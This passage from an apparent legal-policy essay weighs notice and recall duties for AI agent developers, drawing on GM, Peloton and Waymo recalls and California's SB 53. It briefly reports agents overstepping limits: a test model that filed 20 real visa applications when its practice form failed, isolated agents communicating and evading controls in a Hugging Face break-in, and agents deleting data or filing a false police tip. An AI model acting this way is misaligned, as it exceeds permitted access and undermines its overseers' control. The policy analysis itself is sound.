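In the United States, Congress might limit what states can require of developers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Under this proposal, states could still enforce general laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect consumers.

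Only Congress can put the Trump AI framework into effect, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the effort could fail for lack of consensus. According to the National Law Review, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released two days before the framework takes a different position on developer liability.

The proposal could protect developers in cases that Section 230 does not cover. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that Section 230 concerns published content, while the framework would limit state penalties for unlawful conduct involving AI models. Such conduct can include an agent's actions as well as what it writes.

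The recommendation's effect on a notice rule would depend on who did wrong. If a customer told the agent to knock a competitor's website offline, the attack would be a third party's unlawful conduct, and a state might be unable to penalise the developer even after 50 complaints. The customer in the ferry example made a lawful request, so the developer would have a much weaker claim to protection. The law firm Alston & Bird finds it unclear how far the recommendation is meant to override state law. "Penalize" might refer only to fines, or also to damages in private lawsuits.

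In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) expects disputes over where a developer's duty to design a safe product ends and liability for what its users do begins. Tran thinks a specific requirement, such as California's rule that companion chatbots must have crisis-prevention protocols, would probably survive a legal challenge, but that duties to keep monitoring users, or to adapt safeguards as their behaviour changes, would be easier to challenge.

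A duty to act on complaints has something in common with both. A state could make the duty safer by specifying a procedure, such as requiring developers to publish a contact address, preserve relevant logs and respond within 24 hours. It could also put the duty on deployers, since the recommendation mentions only developers. A deployer might then cite another part of the framework, which would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that are lawful without AI.

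### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't see what other people's copies do or switch them off.

Notices can still work for some open models, because many businesses use these models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI. These companies also record model calls against an account, so Chocron and colleagues include them in their tracing method. A hosting company could act on the ferry company's complaint much as OpenAI could. The method does not cover people who run a model on computers they control. In that case, only the operator can stop the agent directly, though a website can block it and a cloud host can cut off any machines it rents to the operator.

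The original developer could still have a limited duty. After a credible notice, it could stop distributing the faulty version, publish a corrected one and warn the hosting companies. It could not make anyone install the corrected version, and some people might remove the safeguards from that version too. Making the developer pay for all the harm done after the notice by copies other people run would in effect be strict liability, because the developer would be liable even if it had done everything it could.

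But if the developer owed only this limited duty, it could easily avoid liability by publishing the weights. Courts could fill the gap through negligence law by asking whether the developer should have released the model at all, given what it knew or should have found out.

### Fixes that affect everyone

The developer could respond to the ferry company by training its model never to load the same page repeatedly. This would protect other websites but break agents that businesses use to check their own sites for outages every few seconds. The travel company could instead limit its agent to one visit an hour to any site, which would hardly affect its customers. A duty to act should therefore require the narrowest measure that works, and courts should look first to the company that can take it.

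Sometimes no narrow measure exists. Suppose price alerts are worth $100,000 a month to the travel company's customers and do $5,000 of damage to other people's websites. If the company is only liable for harm after notice, it can keep the alerts and pay the $5,000, but if the law requires it to end the harm, it has to withdraw a service worth 20 times as much. Paying is the better result for a crashed website, as long as the owner receives full compensation. But when an agent changes patients' prescriptions, paying for the harm instead of stopping it is not acceptable. The company should switch off that function at once and restore it only after testing a repair.

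Switching off an agent can also be dangerous. Kolt notes that terminating agents in high-stakes settings may be costly or impractical. A hospital that relies on an agent to schedule operations would need staff ready to take over before anyone shut the agent down, so the duty should allow time for that unless leaving the agent running would put patients at greater risk than shutting it down immediately.

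### Faults that appear only in combination

The agent's behaviour may have a cause that neither company could have found alone. Suppose the travel company's browsing tool returns a blank page whenever a website is slow, and the developer's model responds to a blank page by trying again immediately. Each works well in its own company's tests, but together they send a site more requests the slower it gets, until it crashes.

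Staufer and colleagues describe this division in business platforms, where the platform can't anticipate every use and the deployer can't inspect how the model works. *Operational Identity* (2026) cites research by Hu and colleagues, who argue that separate logs for each component are not enough when harm comes from a combination no single party designed. Investigators need records that connect the components. In the ferry case, they would have to match each blank page in the travel company's log to the model's next decision in the developer's log.

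*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that companies agree in advance on who is accountable for what, so that nobody has to identify one decisive culprit afterwards. A notice rule could set a default for companies without such an agreement. The travel company would disable the browsing tool while both companies investigated, because it could do so quickly and without affecting the developer's other customers. The developer would have to help reproduce the fault with that tool. If either company withheld its records, a court could presume that the fault was on its side.

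The developer's duty should grow if it receives similar complaints about other deployers. Each deployer might reasonably blame its own tool, and only the developer could notice that they all used the same model.

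## Can a notice duty sit on top of other liability? Product recalls

A carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes can owe damages to everyone hurt in the resulting crashes. Once the company learns of the fault, American law also requires it to tell the regulator, write to the owners and repair the cars for free. Meeting either obligation does not excuse the company from the other. The law could treat AI agents the same way, making developers liable for defects or carelessness from the first harm and also giving them a notice duty to report and repair a danger once they learn of it.

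Haykel argues for exploring combinations of this kind because each approach to agent harms has gaps. One gap in damages claims is that a victim's own fault can bar recovery. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing, and Haykel counts 33 states that cut off recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. A court might call Fowler careless for logging OpenAI's agent into his grocery account, but a duty to repair the payment safeguard would apply regardless.

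Offering immunity in exchange for good conduct leaves different gaps. Haykel discusses California's SB 813, a bill that would give developers a defence against injury and property claims if they passed an audit by a private body. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors use them, provided the developers publish documentation that includes known failures. Haykel worries that auditors would compete for clients by being lenient, that an audit could be out of date within weeks, and that the riskiest companies might not volunteer. A recall duty, which Haykel does not propose, would help with the last two problems because it would bind every company and cover faults that an audit had missed.

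### Three duties in American product law

The oldest of these duties comes from judges. Many courts make a seller warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product law would find a seller careless for staying silent if a reasonable seller would have given a warning, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
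2. It can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk.
3. It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

A developer can usually meet the second and third conditions for its own customers, because it has their email addresses. It can't warn the gym customer, since nobody knows whose booking an agent will cancel next. Under the restatement, a seller does not have to recall a product unless the government requires it, but a seller that starts a recall voluntarily can be liable for handling it carelessly.

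Congress added a duty to report dangerous consumer products. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. If the company is unsure, it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by looking into complaints with due care, so the duty has a constructive knowledge standard.

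Carmakers must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that it exists. In 1983 a federal court held, in a case against General Motors, that the duty also applies once a company should have decided, so a company can't postpone the duty by putting off the decision. Since 2000, carmakers have also had to send NHTSA regular data on injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs, so that its staff can look for patterns themselves.

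### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars because of a weak ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that people at the company had known about parts of the problem for more than a decade.

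- **2002:** Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it although the supplier's tests showed that it turned too easily. In an email he called it "the switch from hell".
- **2004–2005:** GM staff found that the new Chevrolet Cobalt could stall when a driver bumped the key. They considered a better switch that would have added about 90 cents to the cost of each car, but rejected it. They classed stalling as an inconvenience because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags. GM told dealers to advise customers who complained to take heavy items off their key rings.
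- **July 2005:** Amber Rose, who was 16, died in Maryland when her Cobalt hit a tree and its airbag did not inflate.
- **2006:** DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later struggled to understand why newer cars did not have the problem.
- **2007:** A Wisconsin state trooper worked out that the position of the key had probably disabled the airbags in a fatal crash. GM's files contained a copy of his report, but the company did not follow it up.
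- **Spring 2012:** By this point, as GM later admitted, some of its staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags.
- **April 2013:** A lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in Georgia in 2010, questioned DeGiorgio under oath. The family's expert had taken old and new switches apart and found that GM had changed the part.
- **February 2014:** GM notified NHTSA and began the recall.

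GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths. The compensation fund it later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid out $594.5 million. GM also paid $900 million to settle a criminal case, $575 million to settle suits by victims and shareholders, $120 million to states and a $35 million fine to NHTSA. Including the fund's payouts, the total was more than $2.2 billion. Better switches for all 2.6 million cars would have cost about $2.3 million, at 90 cents each.

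The case supports keeping both kinds of liability. A private lawsuit exposed the changed part after NHTSA's staff had considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it. But repairing the cars took a recall. The fine for reporting late was the largest the law then allowed, yet it equalled only about two hours of GM's revenue, so a notice duty alone would have been a weak deterrent.

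The GM case also shows that a company can receive many warnings without understanding them. GM's engineers knew about the stalling and its lawyers knew about the airbags, but for years nobody connected the two. OpenAI had a similar problem with the warnings that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Peloton's treadmill

Peloton started receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects under its rear, and that some of the people were injured. It did not report this to the CPSC until March 2021, by which time it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death and 13 of injuries. When the agency warned the public that April, Peloton called the warning misleading. It agreed to a recall in May, and its chief executive apologised for the delay.

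In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, $16 million for reporting late and the rest for distributing treadmills after the recall. The CPSC only had to compare the dates of the complaints with the date of the report, whereas a rule requiring proof that the treadmill was defective could have led to years of argument about the design.

### Waymo's software recalls

Owners have to bring a recalled car to a garage, and American regulators have estimated that about a quarter of recalled cars never get repaired. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, can send a software repair to its whole fleet. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software misjudged where the pickup would go. Waymo had updated every car by 12 January 2024 and filed a formal recall of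 444 vehicles the next month.

The second car made the same mistake as the first before anyone could have acted on a notice. Copies of an AI agent also share faults. Repairing a shared fault quickly limits the harm but cannot prevent all of it, so people hurt before the repair still need a claim for damages.

A repair can also fail even when it reaches every vehicle. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, including some after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. A recall duty for agents would therefore need someone outside the company to check the repair, as the school district did using the cameras on its buses.

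### What transfers to agents

The trigger for product recalls also works well for AI agents. "Information that reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous covers complaints, test results and logs, and it does not require a company to be certain. It would have applied to OpenAI by 27 June 2026 at the latest, when staff knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. An agent should be easier to repair than a car if it runs on its developer's servers. Repairs are harder if a deployer has chosen to stay on an older version, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

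Defining a fault is harder. Every early Cobalt had the same weak switch, which an engineer could measure. An agent may misbehave once in 10,000 tasks, and a developer that sees one unauthorised purchase cannot immediately tell whether it resulted from a defect or reflects the technology's ordinary error rate. If developers had to report every such event within 24 hours, the regulator would get far more reports than it could read. Vehicle law suggests that developers could instead report serious harm or a failed safeguard within a day or so, and send regular counts of everything else.

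Even serious incidents are hard to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The largest difference is that no American agency does for AI agents what NHTSA does for cars. NHTSA employs engineers, can demand records and can order a recall if a company refuses to start one. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Mark Warner, would improve how the government tracks AI incidents, but tracking is only the first part of NHTSA's job. The EU's Product Liability Directive has some of the effect of a recall duty because it can make a developer pay damages for failing to supply a safety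 update.

### California's SB 53

California already requires some AI companies to report incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office.

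The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
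- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Few of the agent incidents of 2026 would have triggered a duty to report. The PocketOS deletion, the false police tip and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in only if the agents' evasion of their controls fell into the fourth category, which is arguable.

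SB 53 also does not require developers to repair a fault or compensate anyone. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers, much less than Peloton paid in its treadmill case. Because the 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that reads fewer of its logs will have fewer incidents to report.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

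On paper, the White House has asked for much more. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form and looked for the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

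The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded on 9 October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published its full statement. The Force said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act swiftly to remedy "any and all harm". It added that this process "is not optional" and that it expected Anthropic to help the affected organisations and any Americans who had suffered harm. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's AI framework contained no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

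The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. A federal body generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies, and the statement named no statute, deadline or penalty. It relied on the agreement that AI companies had signed at the White House in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. One of the Force's leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to report incidents.

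The demand could still affect companies indirectly. Another of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue a company for deceiving the public by breaking its promises. Hoefer notes that, the day after the Force's meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A victim's lawyer could cite those practices as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. But the Force's statement would not give a victim the right to sue a company that simply kept quiet about an incident.

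A binding deadline would have required Anthropic to disclose the false police tip sooner. The company disclosed it 11 days after finding it. Under the CPSC's rule, it would have had 24 hours, assuming the facts were already clear, and under the rule for carmakers it would have had five working days.

### Do penalties for knowing discourage record-keeping?

If a company owes more once it knows about a danger, its staff may avoid writing anything down. Some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A 2008 GM training presentation taught staff to avoid words such as "defect" and to write instead that a part "does not perform to design". Ordinary lawsuits also encourage this caution, since a victim can use a company's documents to prove negligence, but a notice duty adds to it.

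A developer can expect to save money by not reporting a fault. Suppose it finds a fault that nobody outside has noticed, and reporting it would mean paying $3 million in refunds. If it stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out and makes it pay the refunds plus a penalty. Staying quiet is cheaper on average unless the penalty is more than $27 million, but the CPSC can seek at most $17.15 million for a related series of violations. If better records raised the chance of discovery to 20%, a penalty of just over $12 million would make reporting cheaper.

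One reply is to reduce the legal risk of reporting. A company that reports to the CPSC does not have to admit that its product is defective. If it is ready to start a recall within 20 working days, the agency's staff will normally not make a preliminary finding of a defect. Federal courts also generally bar victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. American aviation goes further, in that pilots who report an unintentional rule violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime.

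The Justice Department took a similar approach in guidance for prosecutors on 3 December 2026. When prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme, they can count it strongly in the company's favour if it caught a problem early enough to fix and report it, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The guidance creates no new legal obligations. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such protection makes sense if it covers only fines. If it also blocked victims' claims, a developer could avoid paying for a first harm by reporting it, and would again have little reason to test its agents before release.

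The other reply is to penalise companies for not looking, as the CPSC's constructive knowledge standard does. The Justice Department's guidance takes a similar approach, as Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people told an AI system and what the system did, and whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", under which the model's supplier does not store prompts or answers.

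Many businesses choose zero data retention for good reasons. A hospital, for instance, doesn't want patients' details on another company's servers. A penalty for every missing record would push businesses into keeping data that privacy law encourages them to delete. A narrower duty would avoid most of this conflict. A developer or deployer could log an agent's actions, such as the bookings it changed and the payments it made, without storing the conversations that led to them. The log would often show that an agent had cancelled a stranger's appointment, though not always why.
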